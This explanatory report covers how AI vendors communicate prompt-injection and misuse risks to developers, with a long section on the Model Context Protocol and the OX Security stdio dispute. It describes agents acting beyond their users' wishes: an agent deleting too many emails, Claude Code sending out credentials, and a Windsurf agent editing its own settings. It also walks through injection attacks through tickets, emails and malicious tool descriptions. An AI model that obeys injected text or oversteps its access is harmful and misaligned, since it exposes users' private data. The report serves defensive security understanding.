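# How AI tool vendors communicate known misuse and injection risks to developers

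## How vendors tell developers about prompt injection and misuse

Developers usually build AI software from parts supplied by others. They rent access to a language model (a system such as Claude or GPT that reads and produces text), pick a library that lets the model operate other programs, and connect the result to their company's data. The vendors of these parts range from large companies to volunteers who maintain open-source code, and they know of several ways the finished product can go wrong. One is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows text as an instruction when it was reading that text as data. Another is misuse, the harmful use of an agent's tools and access by a user, by an attacker or through the model's own mistake.

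Vendors tell developers about known prompt injection and misuse risks through documentation, warnings, default settings and public notices of flaws. Some of these reach developers as they make a risky decision, but others are on pages they may never open.

### An agent and a hostile ticket

An agent is an AI system that decides which actions to take and then takes them, which is roughly how Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, defined it in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. The model itself only produces text. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. When the model's output contains a tool call (a short structured text with a tool's name and inputs), the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. An agent framework is a library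 that provides this loop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose specification includes security warnings, provides a common way to connect tools.

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with three tools: one reads customers' tickets, one looks up customer records and one sends email. An attacker opens a ticket that complains about a late parcel and adds that, to verify the order, the support assistant must email the last ten customers' addresses to an outside account. The program fetches the ticket and places it in the model's input, after the developer's own instructions. If the model follows the extra sentence as an instruction, it outputs calls to look up the customers and send the email, and the program runs them. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or an ordinary software bug, because the developer had already given the agent permission to make every one of those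 calls.

This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside material that the agent fetched. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists tickets among the carriers, along with documents, tool results and web pages. At a conference reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, explained that the attack works because a model processes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved content as one sequence, with no reliable mechanism for giving one part more authority than another. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison, 2025).

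Real attacks can be much more convincing than the shop's ticket. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorization to fetch employee profiles, and worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss attacks like this because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response. The victim may therefore not notice an attack if, for example, the shop's agent leaks the addresses but still writes a good reply about the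 parcel.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's essay is best known for a rule of thumb about which agents are dangerous. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three properties, and Willison calls the combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data away.

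The customer records, the tickets and the email tool give the shop's agent all three. The remedy is to remove one. Limiting lookups to the record of the person who opened the ticket helps, as long as ordinary code, not the model, determines whose record that is. Limiting email to that person does not help, because that person is the attacker.

Outward communication is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison notes that a tool can pass stolen information to an attacker just by loading an image or offering the user a link to click. A single component can also combine all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

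Meta turned the idea into a "Rule of Two," under which an agent should have no more than two of the properties in one session without human approval. Poireault reports that Fogel called both versions helpful heuristics but not complete defenses, and said that researchers had already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. For example, an agent that reads hostile text and can delete files could do damage without an outward channel.

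### Why the risk counts as known

Vendors have said publicly that they have no complete fix for prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that "No model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs". Most recently, Mick McNeil, chief executive of the agent company Deliverance AI, said that "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection", as quoted on 2 December in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026).

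Models have become much harder to hijack, and some recent attack success rates are near zero, but the rates vary with the safeguards in use and where the attack is placed. The Decoder reported that no attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded with Auto Mode on, a setting that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without those two protections, the success rate was 3.7%. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked the browser agent of the earlier Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed.

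A low success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

For a developer, the difference between these figures matters more than the best figure. Developers who call a model from their own programs may not get the scanning and blocking that the vendor has added to its own product, and the vendor is the obvious party to tell them this.

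No complete fix is available, so the useful advice is mostly about limiting damage. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so the refund software caps the amount. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's position would be subject to, and build those.

### Misuse of an agent and unsafe use of a library

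Misuse happens through access the agent legitimately has. Anthropic sorts the risks by source: a user who directs the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness; a model that takes a harmful action nobody asked for; or an outside attacker, whose methods include prompt injection.

Vendors test for misuse and prompt injection separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time when given 61 plainly malicious coding requests, ten times each. This measures how the model responds to malicious users, so developers can't use it to judge how the model handles a ticket containing injected instructions. Harm is harder to test for when no one intends it. Anthropic describes an agent asked to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions,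 but the agent deletes every email that fits either.

Prompt injection and misuse can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included a request, placed among ordinary setup steps, to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee entered the prompt, a defense that looks for departures from what the user wants would not have detected the attack.

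Unsafe use occurs when a developer mistakenly uses a library or tool in a way that leaves the application open to attack. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, repeats an example from the writer Elena Cross. A tool displays a desktop notification by adding the message text to a command and passing the result to the operating system. If the message contains a semicolon and a second command, the machine runs that command too. The attack doesn't require manipulating a model, and programmers have known how to prevent it for decades. Willison counts such errors among those that developers can easily fix, whereas prompt injection is not generally considered easy to fix.

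An attack can combine prompt injection with a flaw in a tool's code. For example, a malicious ticket can get an agent to call a notification tool, and a flaw in that tool then lets the attacker run a command. The framework vendor, the tool's author and the developer who combined their work can each blame one of the others.

### Six channels, from a page to a deletion

A vendor can reach developers before release in six main ways. A documentation page demands the most of its reader, and removal of the unsafe function demands the least. For the shop's lookup tool, they might work like this:

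| Channel | What the vendor does | What the developer must do to stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation page | Explains that tickets can carry instructions and advises limits on lookups | Find the page, read it, remember it and write the limit |
| Security policy | Lists which problems the maintainers will repair and which they leave to developers | Find the policy and work out that the limit is the developer's job |
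| Warning at the point of use | Displays a message when a program gives an agent unlimited lookups | Notice the message and act on it |
| Option named as dangerous | Blocks unlimited lookups until the developer sets an option with "dangerous" in its name | Stop and think before setting it |
| Secure default | Returns only the ticket author's record unless the developer changes a setting | Leave the setting alone |
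| Removal | Deletes the unlimited lookup from the library | Nothing, apart from rewriting any code that relied on it |

A security policy is a file that explains how to report vulnerabilities in a project. Its main readers are security researchers, so it is an odd place to tell developers what they must do themselves.

Claude Code at first asked for permission before every file change, command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. Those prompts concern an agent's individual actions, so the figure doesn't directly apply to a message that a developer sees once while installing a library. But the finding suggests that developers will give a vendor's warnings only limited attention.

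An opt-in flag is an option that a developer must set before a risky function will run. The function is off by default, and the flag's name can add a warning that stays in the code, where reviewers can see it. The web library React, for example, has a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. A blander name gives less warning. Claude's extension for the Chrome browser has a mode called "Act without asking", which accurately describes the convenience but doesn't suggest that someone other than the user might make the request. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. The firm rated the flaw high by default and critical with that mode on, because the reading then happens silently (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

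Secure defaults can also reduce the number of warnings. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox (a restricted environment) that denies network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. In 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans, replacing many human approvals with automated checks. Safety then depends more on those checks, and Anthropic estimates that auto mode catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps.

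Removing the function is the most reliable of the six methods, but vendors have the most reason to avoid it because it breaks working programs. Developers who still need the function may stay on the old version and miss later fixes.

### Advisories and CVEs

An advisory is a public notice that describes a vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. Advisories reach developers after release, when the flawed code is already running in their products. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability. Automated scanners check a program's components against lists of CVEs, so a security team can learn that it runs an affected version even if nobody there has read the vendor's announcement.

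*The Shorthand Guide to Everything Agentic Security* describes CVE-2025-59536, a Claude Code flaw with a severity of 8.7 out of 10 that let code inside a project run before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic explains that flaws of this kind could affect a developer who downloaded someone else's project to review a change. Claude Code read the project's settings file during startup, so it ran any command an attacker had put there before asking "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading project settings.

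A CVE suits this case because there is a faulty version and a repaired one. The shop's agent, however, works as its developer designed it, and no upgrade makes it safe to combine those three tools. Vendors can still close particular attack routes. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers hijacked between 2023 and 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. If the vendor hosts the product, such a fix can reach every customer at once. If the product is a library, each developer has to install the new version, and their scanner may never alert them to an advisory that has no CVE.

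### Four questions to ask of every case

1. Does the message name the risk? The term "prompt injection" alone may not be enough. Willison finds that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, and then ignore it as the model vendor's problem. "A ticket can make this agent email out your customer records" would be harder to wave away.

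2. Does it reach the developer at the moment of choice? Claude Code's question about trusting a folder was clear enough, but it came moments after the attacker's command had run. A documentation page more often has the opposite fault, since a developer may read it months before writing the code it concerns.

3. What happens if the developer ignores it? An agent whose developer skipped the documentation works just as well in a demonstration as a safe one, so nothing prompts a second look. With a secure default, the developer who reads nothing ends up with the safer program.

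4. Who must act? McNeil's answer is that banks stay accountable when their agents fail. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves that vendors can do nothing to protect them, which goes a little far, since a vendor still chooses what its tools can reach when they arrive. Anthropic divides the work: model developers have to make models more robust, while the organizations that deploy agents restrict their access, monitor them and keep logs. Much depends on where that line falls. A written warning leaves the same repair to every developer who uses the product, and a vendor that changes a default makes it once.

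## Warnings in the Model Context Protocol specification

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies heavily on written warnings in its specification, the document that defines how AI applications and tools exchange messages. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. MCP is widely used, so many developers have to handle whatever the specification leaves to them. In announcing the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building MCP software.

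### How MCP works and where hostile text gets in

The *host* is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding agent. The host runs a *client* for each server it connects to, a component that exchanges messages with that server. In the shop example, the support application would be the host, and the tickets, customer records and email system might each have their own MCP server.

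MCP splits the agent's usual loop between the host, client and server. The client first requests a list of tools from the server, and the host adds the server's descriptions of those tools to the model's input. When the model outputs a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

Outside text therefore reaches the model by two main routes. The more obvious is the tool result. Even a trustworthy server returns whatever customers wrote, as with the shop's hostile ticket.

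The other route is the tool description, which the server's operator controls and the model reads before it calls any tool. The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. To avoid notice, the server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use.

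The risks also depend on where the server runs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the designers originally had in mind a single application talking to a server process on the same machine. In this setup, called the stdio transport, the client starts the server by running a command (a practice that is the subject of a separate dispute). MCP also works over HTTP, which allows the server to be remote. A remote server may belong to a stranger, and other strangers may be able to reach it.

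### Which of the warnings are binding

The Model Context Protocol overview gives a few words the fixed meanings they have in technical standards "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice open.

Under the specification's security principles, users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and hosts must not send a user's data elsewhere without consent. Tools "represent arbitrary code execution", so developers must treat them with caution, and "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Strictly speaking, none of these principles is a requirement, because "must" is in lower case throughout and the specification defines it as a requirement only when it is in capitals.

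The Model Context Protocol specification is less strict about user consent on its tools page than in its overview. Someone who reads only the overview would probably conclude that consent is compulsory. The tools page says there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. By convention, the capitalized word allows exceptions, so a reader who knows this would conclude that an agent may run tools without asking if its developer has a good reason.

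The overview also acknowledges that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Developers SHOULD therefore build consent and authorization into their applications, add access controls, follow good security practice and consider privacy. They SHOULD also clearly document the security implications, which leaves them to warn others about the risks.

The main protections in the current text fall out as follows:

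| Status | Servers | Clients and hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory (MUST) | Validate all tool inputs; implement "proper access controls"; limit how often callers can use tools; sanitize tool outputs | Treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server; never fetch remote parts of a tool's input definition automatically |
| Mandatory once a developer adopts the authorization rules | Check every access token and accept only tokens issued for that server | Name the intended server when requesting a token; send a server only tokens from its own authorization service |
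| Recommended (SHOULD) | Tell clients which permissions an operation requires | Request only the permissions needed; ask the user to confirm sensitive operations; show tool inputs before sending them; validate results before the model reads them; keep logs; make clear which tools the model can use |
| Optional | Authorization as a whole; labels describing what a tool does | Authorization as a whole; custom login methods |

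The specification places most of its mandatory duties for handling hostile text on the server, and a malicious server will ignore them. An honest server can try to comply, but the tools page doesn't define "sanitize", and removing injected instructions from a customer's complaint is the same filtering problem that OpenAI said often requires software to detect a lie. The client is better placed to protect its user from a malicious server, but the specification only recommends that it check results before the model reads them.

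The requirement for "proper access controls" is also somewhat at odds with optional authorization. A developer can reconcile the two by deciding that a server offering public weather data needs no access controls. But the wording is little help in harder cases, such as a server that at first offered only weather data and now also returns the addresses of a company's staff.

The tools page of the MCP specification has four normative (binding) security requirements for servers alone, so Mohiuddin is wrong to state, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that the specification has none. It is fairer to say that several of the binding requirements are too vague to test. A server could hardly fail a test for "proper" controls when nobody has specified what they are.

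The warnings also do poorly at naming the risk. The term "prompt injection" appears neither in the overview's security principles nor in the tools page's security list. The nearest equivalent is the advice to show users a tool's inputs to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning data leaving without permission. A developer who had never heard of the attack would not learn from this that an agent might follow instructions in a support ticket.

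### What changed in July 2026

The security wording for tools has barely changed. The revision of 5 November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, 2024) already included the four server duties, and the consent principles match those in the previous revision, of 25 November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 2026 changes mostly concern connections and logins.

The largest change was the removal of sessions. Previously, a server could issue a session identifier that the client attached to all its later requests. Now each request is independent. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to pass back in later calls. If the server has no login, anyone who obtains that identifier can use the basket, so the maintainers advise developers to make the identifier hard to guess and to let it expire. If there is a login, the server should check on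 every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. This advice is explicitly non-binding. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) describes the overhaul as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

Other changes turned recommendations from earlier revisions into requirements. For example, according to the release candidate's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may now ask the user for information only while it is handling a request from the client. The rule is meant to ensure that a prompt never appears "out of nowhere". An attacker's server can still ask a misleading question, but only during an operation that the user or the agent started.

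The authorization rules, which build on the login standard OAuth, now guard against a "mix-up" attack. A client that uses many servers may deal with several authorization services, and a malicious service could get the client to send it a login code issued by a legitimate one. When a service's reply names its issuer, the client must compare that name with the one it expected before using the code. Clients must also keep each authorization service's credentials separate.

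One new rule in the Model Context Protocol base specification sets a secure default. A tool's input definition can now refer to another definition at a web address. If a client fetched such addresses automatically, a hostile server could make it send requests to machines inside a company's network. The specification therefore forbids automatic fetching, except as an option that "MUST be disabled by default". The maintainers could make this rule strict because a test can show whether a program fetches the address. There is no such clear test for the instruction to "Validate tool results before passing to LLM".

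The revision also deprecates sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months. Removing it would eliminate one way for a server to send its own text to the model, although the maintainers' only advice for replacing it is to connect servers directly to a model provider.

### Tool annotations: labels from a source that may lie

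A tool annotation is a label with which a server describes a tool's behavior. The maintainers added annotations in the revision of 26 March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, and a Model Context Protocol blog post gives their default values and an example of how a client might use each one:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if the server declares nothing | Possible use by a client |
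|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | If yes, warn before running it |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes | If yes, examine the output for untrusted content |

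By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can delete things, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. A server developer who omits annotations therefore gets more confirmation prompts, which is the right result. The maintainers report that in practice many servers ship without annotations and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A server can annotate a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the C# SDK reference manual, repeats this warning where programmers will see it when they look up the feature, which is better timing than a warning in a general security chapter. But the annotations don't help a client decide which servers to trust, and the protocol doesn't verify the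 names that servers report for themselves.

MCP's designers recognized before releasing annotations that clients might not be able to trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, wrote during the review that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

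There is a decent case for that compromise, because labels can be useful even though some servers provide false ones. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to trust their labels and can use them to decide which calls need approval. A display title is useful even from an unknown server, since the worst outcome is a badly named tool. A program that enforces rules can also use annotations as one input, for example to block tools that reach external systems once a session has accessed private data.

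But accurate labels may not stop an attack either. In the shop, the ticket reader and the customer lookup are truthfully labeled read-only. Sending an email adds something without deleting anything, so the email tool's developer would follow the maintainers' advice by marking it non-destructive. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools, and otherwise warns only about destructive ones, would let the attack proceed without asking the user. The fourth hint is more useful here, because a rule against outside communication after reading customer records would block the email. But the ticket reader is hard to label with this hint, because it queries one internal database, which sounds like a closed system, while strangers write the contents. The maintainers advise treating anything considered external to a tool as a possible source of untrusted content, but a developer could honestly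 consider the database internal.

The MCP maintainers acknowledge in a post that a single tool's labels can't capture risks that depend on what else is in the session. Their example is Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. They point out that MCP makes this combination easy to assemble because users routinely mix tools from several servers. When they wrote the post, five proposals for new or related labels were open, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI, which had found gaps while running MCP in production.

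So far, clients have made modest use of the existing annotations, most often to decide when to ask for confirmation. According to the same post, no MCP client shows annotations in its approval prompts or lets users filter tools by them, and most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. The closest thing to a filter in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations.

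### The NSA's criticism

In its May 2026 information sheet, the NSA concluded that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". It compared MCP to early web protocols, which also gave developers much freedom and little guidance on safe use. The agency worked from the November 2025 revision of the specification, so some of its criticisms now need adjusting.

Its point about approval still holds. A user may approve a server once, after which the server can gain new capabilities or reach new data without anyone approving the change. The WhatsApp demonstration exploited this. Under the current rules, a server may not show different tools to different connections, which removes one way of hiding tools, but its list of tools MAY still change over time. A server SHOULD notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. The tools page does not require the client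 to then ask the user again, and the notification offers little protection against a dishonest server because the server itself sends it.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) know that changes after approval are a problem. MCP's Security Interest Group, a forum that examines threats and passes work to the responsible teams, lists such changes among its subjects. MCP's description of the group treats it as still an open question whether such a change should count as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again or a security event.

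The second main criticism concerns access control. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication (checking who is calling), and that those with a login often don't distinguish between people who may read data and people who may change or delete it. This criticism also still applies after the revision. The Model Context Protocol authorization page still reads, "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". Developers who support it over HTTP SHOULD follow the official method, while those using stdio SHOULD NOT follow it and should instead take credentials from the environment in which the program runs.

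The July revision addresses some of the NSA's concerns. The agency warned that attackers could hijack sessions. MCP no longer has sessions at the protocol level, although an attacker can still use a stolen access token. The agency also worried about servers sending requests to clients, and the new rule allows these requests only as part of operations already under way.

The NSA told organizations to go beyond the protocol's suggestions. It recommended running each tool in a sandbox, filtering outgoing traffic, treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, and logging each call with its exact inputs. It also advised choosing maintained projects, since the MCP project has archived many popular servers. These measures work whether or not the model follows an injected instruction.

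### The case for leaving enforcement to developers

MCP's designers have a reasonable argument for not enforcing user consent through the protocol. A protocol governs the messages between two programs. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host controls connections, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent, and none of this is visible in the messages. If the protocol required each call to carry a mark meaning "the user agreed", a careless client could attach the mark to every call, and the server could not tell whether the user had agreed.

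The host is also the only part with access to the whole session. The email server has no way to detect that the agent has just read a hostile ticket, so the host has to enforce any rule about dangerous combinations of tools. Hosts also differ a lot in what protection suits them. An approval prompt before each call might suit someone trying out a downloaded server, but it would make an overnight coding agent useless, and a sandbox might protect that agent's developer better. The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. They argue that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, "not a boolean hint".

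This explains convincingly why MCP can't guarantee consent, but it is a less convincing reason for not requiring more. No standard can force programmers to obey it, and that includes the rules MCP already marks as MUST. But testers can check whether a requirement is met, and customers can demand that it is. Since July, a proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the project's conformance tests include a matching scenario, and the same tests help to grade the official SDKs. A rule that clients must ask users again when an approved tool's description changes looks testable in this way. The client would store the approved text, compare it with the new text and stop if they differ. The drawback is that frequent harmless edits would produce many prompts, which users tend to approve without reading. The maintainers could weigh that drawback, but nothing in the nature of protocols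 prevents them from adopting such a rule.

*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) addresses links that install a local server in one click and could run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. The proposal, now final, calls for clients to get explicit consent before running any such installation command. Consent at installation is a much narrower problem than consent to every tool call, and the user is actually making a decision at that point.

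### Servers on the open internet

Authentication is optional in MCP, and one measurement suggests that many developers leave it out. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's blog post, cites a May 2026 measurement by Zhou and colleagues, who identified 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that 40.55% exposed tools without authentication. Waxell points out that these servers are not misconfigured under the specification, which permits this.

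The count shows how often developers of remote servers leave out authentication when the specification lets them. It can't be extended to servers that run on the user's own machine. Leaving authentication out isn't necessarily a mistake, since a developer may intend the server to offer only public information. The count also doesn't measure prompt injection, because a server that authenticates users correctly will still deliver an authorized agent a ticket containing malicious instructions.

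## The dispute over commands launched by MCP software kits

An MCP client starts a server that uses the stdio transport by running a command. In 2026 the security company OX Security argued that MCP's SDKs make it too easy for an attacker to choose that command, and that one change to the SDKs would protect every product that uses them. Anthropic called the behavior expected. A revised security policy advised caution, but the SDKs had no fix as of July.

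### How a setting becomes a command

To connect a stdio server, a developer gives the SDK the name of a program and a list of arguments for it. In an example from OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the program is Python and the argument is `myapp.py`, the file that contains the server. The SDK passes both to the operating system, which starts the program. The client and the program then exchange messages as text.

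This is harmless when the developer writes both values into the code, because an attacker who could alter them could also alter the rest of the application.

The danger comes when the application takes the values from someone else. Suppose the shop lets its staff add tools to the support agent through a web form, with one box for the program and another for the arguments. If the application copies their contents into the SDK's two values, anyone who can submit the form can run any program on the shop's server. OX found that the SDK returns an error if the program isn't an MCP server, but only after the command has run. The attacker can target the customer database directly, without having to trick a model.

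On a personal computer, the same form gives the person filling it in no new access, because they could run the program anyway. Archestra's vendor blog post *MCP STDIO Command Injection* describes stdio as a transport that "assumes one trusted caller", an assumption that fails when several people share one server.

### From a private report to a public dispute

OX's researchers first found the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research agent that let users enter the command for a custom server. They initially suspected an adapter library from LangChain, which makes an agent framework, but then traced the behavior to the MCP code underneath, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

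OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report and promotes its author's own security product. Another blog post, *MCP STDIO RCE by Design*, says that about a week later Anthropic revised its security policy to advise that stdio adapters "should be used with caution". OX said the change "didn't fix anything".

OX also reported the problem to the maintainers of individual products, some of whom were slow to respond. It wrote to those of LangFlow, a tool for building agents, on 11 January and tried repeatedly to reach them. They acknowledged the report directly on 18 March. OX published its findings on 15 April.

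OX directed its demands at Anthropic, which it describes as MCP's maintainer. But Anthropic had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* points out, so the SDKs were already under the foundation when OX made its first report.

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's reply comes from OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on record. OX's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, quotes Anthropic as adding that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX also says that Anthropic made developers responsible for sanitizing inputs (checking or cleaning them before use). VentureBeat treats both points as OX's characterization.

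ITPro quotes another statement from Anthropic to OX, rejecting the report because the user has to approve a "file change". The statement probably concerns a different finding, because the SDK doesn't edit a file when it launches a server. Coding agents such as Claude Code keep their list of servers in a settings file, and OX reported problems with those agents too.

### How many systems are exposed

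OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* puts the scale of the problem at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are OX's own estimates, and the company sells products that detect the problem.

The download figure appears to be the sum of three packages' downloads. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a gateway to many companies' models) and 22 million for FastMCP (a library for building MCP software), which comes to 152 million. Installing a package that depends on the SDK can also download the SDK, so the total may count some installations twice. A bigger problem is that a copy of the SDK is dangerous only in an application that lets an outsider set the command. OX's own product flags stdio settings where user input is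 present, which is a much narrower category than all downloads.

The best evidence that real systems were vulnerable is that OX ran commands on six live platforms with actual users. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, the developer Abderrahmane Smimite calls OX's work well reported but says its headline "frames a narrower technical finding than a casual reader might assume".

### The CVEs in dependent products

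OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVEs, all in products that use the SDKs or copy their behavior, not in the SDKs themselves.

| How an outsider's command got in | Products and CVEs |
|---|---|
| The product accepted a program and arguments as a setting | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
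| The product checked the program's name, but a permitted program could launch others | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
| The web page offered only remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted stdio | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |
| A coding agent read hostile text and edited its own settings file | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |

Some of these attacks required a login, but a login was sometimes easy to get. Bisheng let anyone register. LangFlow, which had no CVE when OX published the advisory, gave a working access token to any visitor. LangFlow's designers meant it to run locally, but OX found 915 copies on the open internet, and the people who put them there share the blame.

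Only the Windsurf attack depends on prompt injection. Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent, and a web page with hidden instructions could get the agent to add a server to the settings file. The editor then ran the new server's command without asking the user. Other coding tools, including Cursor and Claude Code, ask for at least one approval before such an edit, so their vendors don't consider this a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve the edit without knowing what it contains.

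The remaining cases involve unsafe use of a library. LiteLLM fixed its product in version 1.83.7, DocsGPT repaired its hosted service, and Upsonic added a warning in version 0.72.0. OX's main post in April still marked six of the products as "Reported", with no patch or warning.

These CVEs don't help a company that wrote its own settings page around the SDK, because its code contains the same mistake but isn't on any list of vulnerable software.

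Other researchers have also found this pattern. OX's advisory lists five CVEs that they found in 2025 and 2026, all involving untrusted input to stdio settings. One was in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own debugging tool.

### What the security policy covers

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats a client and its stdio server as programs that have to trust each other, because both may run with the same privileges. According to the policy, a hostile server can run any code it likes as soon as the client starts it, and a hostile client can do whatever it wants with a server it launched. The SDK therefore doesn't defend either against the other.

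If an MCP client or server can only crash or stall the other, the maintainers want an ordinary bug report, except when attackers can reach the code through a remote transport or the flaw lets a program escape a sandbox. Companies that run stdio servers with reduced privileges have to enforce the separation themselves, because the "SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox."

This is a clear warning about hostile servers. But OX's complaint is about a non-malicious client that starts the wrong program because an outsider chose it, and the policy's summary page doesn't mention that case. A careful reader could infer that if a server gains full control by running, whoever chooses the server has full control too, but the developers who most need the warning are probably the least likely to work this out.

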